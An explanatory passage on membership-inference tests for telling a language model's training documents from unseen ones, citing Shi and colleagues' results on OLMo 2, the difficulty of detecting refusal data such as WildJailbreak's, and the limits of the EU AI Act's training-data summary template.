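$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score of a training document} > \text{score of an unseen document})$$

Shi and colleagues tried 18 tests for telling training documents from unseen ones on four sizes of OLMo 2. They matched the two groups for vocabulary and length, and where possible for quality and date. They also discarded unseen documents that shared too many phrases with the training corpus. The best tests, including Zlib, had an average AUC of 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

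With an AUC of 0.68, a researcher who was willing to mislabel 5% of unseen documents would detect only about 16% of the documents the model had trained on. This assumes that the scores for both kinds of document follow bell curves of equal width.

Zlib's AUC was 0.78 on mid-training data, compared with 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.67 on post-training data. Shi and colleagues attribute the higher score to the type of data rather than the training stage, because curated mathematics problems such as those in GSM8K were much easier to detect than anything else. They left Flan out because they could not match its documents for length. The 0.78 therefore doesn't show how well the tests would detect instructions or refusals in a mid-training mix.

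Refusals are probably among the harder training data to detect, because they use a few stock sentences. Any model trained on many chatbot conversations will easily predict "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", so a low loss on one refusal is weak evidence that the model trained on it. A long rationale with unusual wording would make a better test document.

Testing thousands of documents together would reduce the random error but would not correct for a poor match between the two groups. When Shi and colleagues deliberately used training documents that differed in distribution from the unseen ones, the AUC of some tests shifted by as much as 0.42. Testing whether Qwen had trained on the refusals in WildJailbreak would require unseen refusals from the same period, in the same style and on the same subjects. Without them, a positive result might reflect only a difference in style.

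### Whether the EU's public summary would help

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The summary covers all of training, from pretraining to post-training. Developers describe their public datasets, licensed data, web crawls, user data and synthetic data, and give the overall amount of text in very broad ranges.

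Parts of the template would be useful. It asks when the developer crawled the web, which helps to show whether chatbot text could have got into the data, and which models generated synthetic data. Outsiders would then learn more than they usually can about the data of developers who currently publish only weights.

It would rarely reveal a late-stage mix, though, because the template has no breakdown by stage. A reader could not tell whether a listed safety dataset went into mid-training or only into post-training, which is the point in dispute. Small datasets may not appear by name, since developers only have to name a public dataset if it exceeds 3% of all public data of its type. Even if OLMo 2 7B had trained on all 17 billion tokens of Flan, that would be about 0.4% of its training data. Soofi S's safety dataset is several hundred times smaller.
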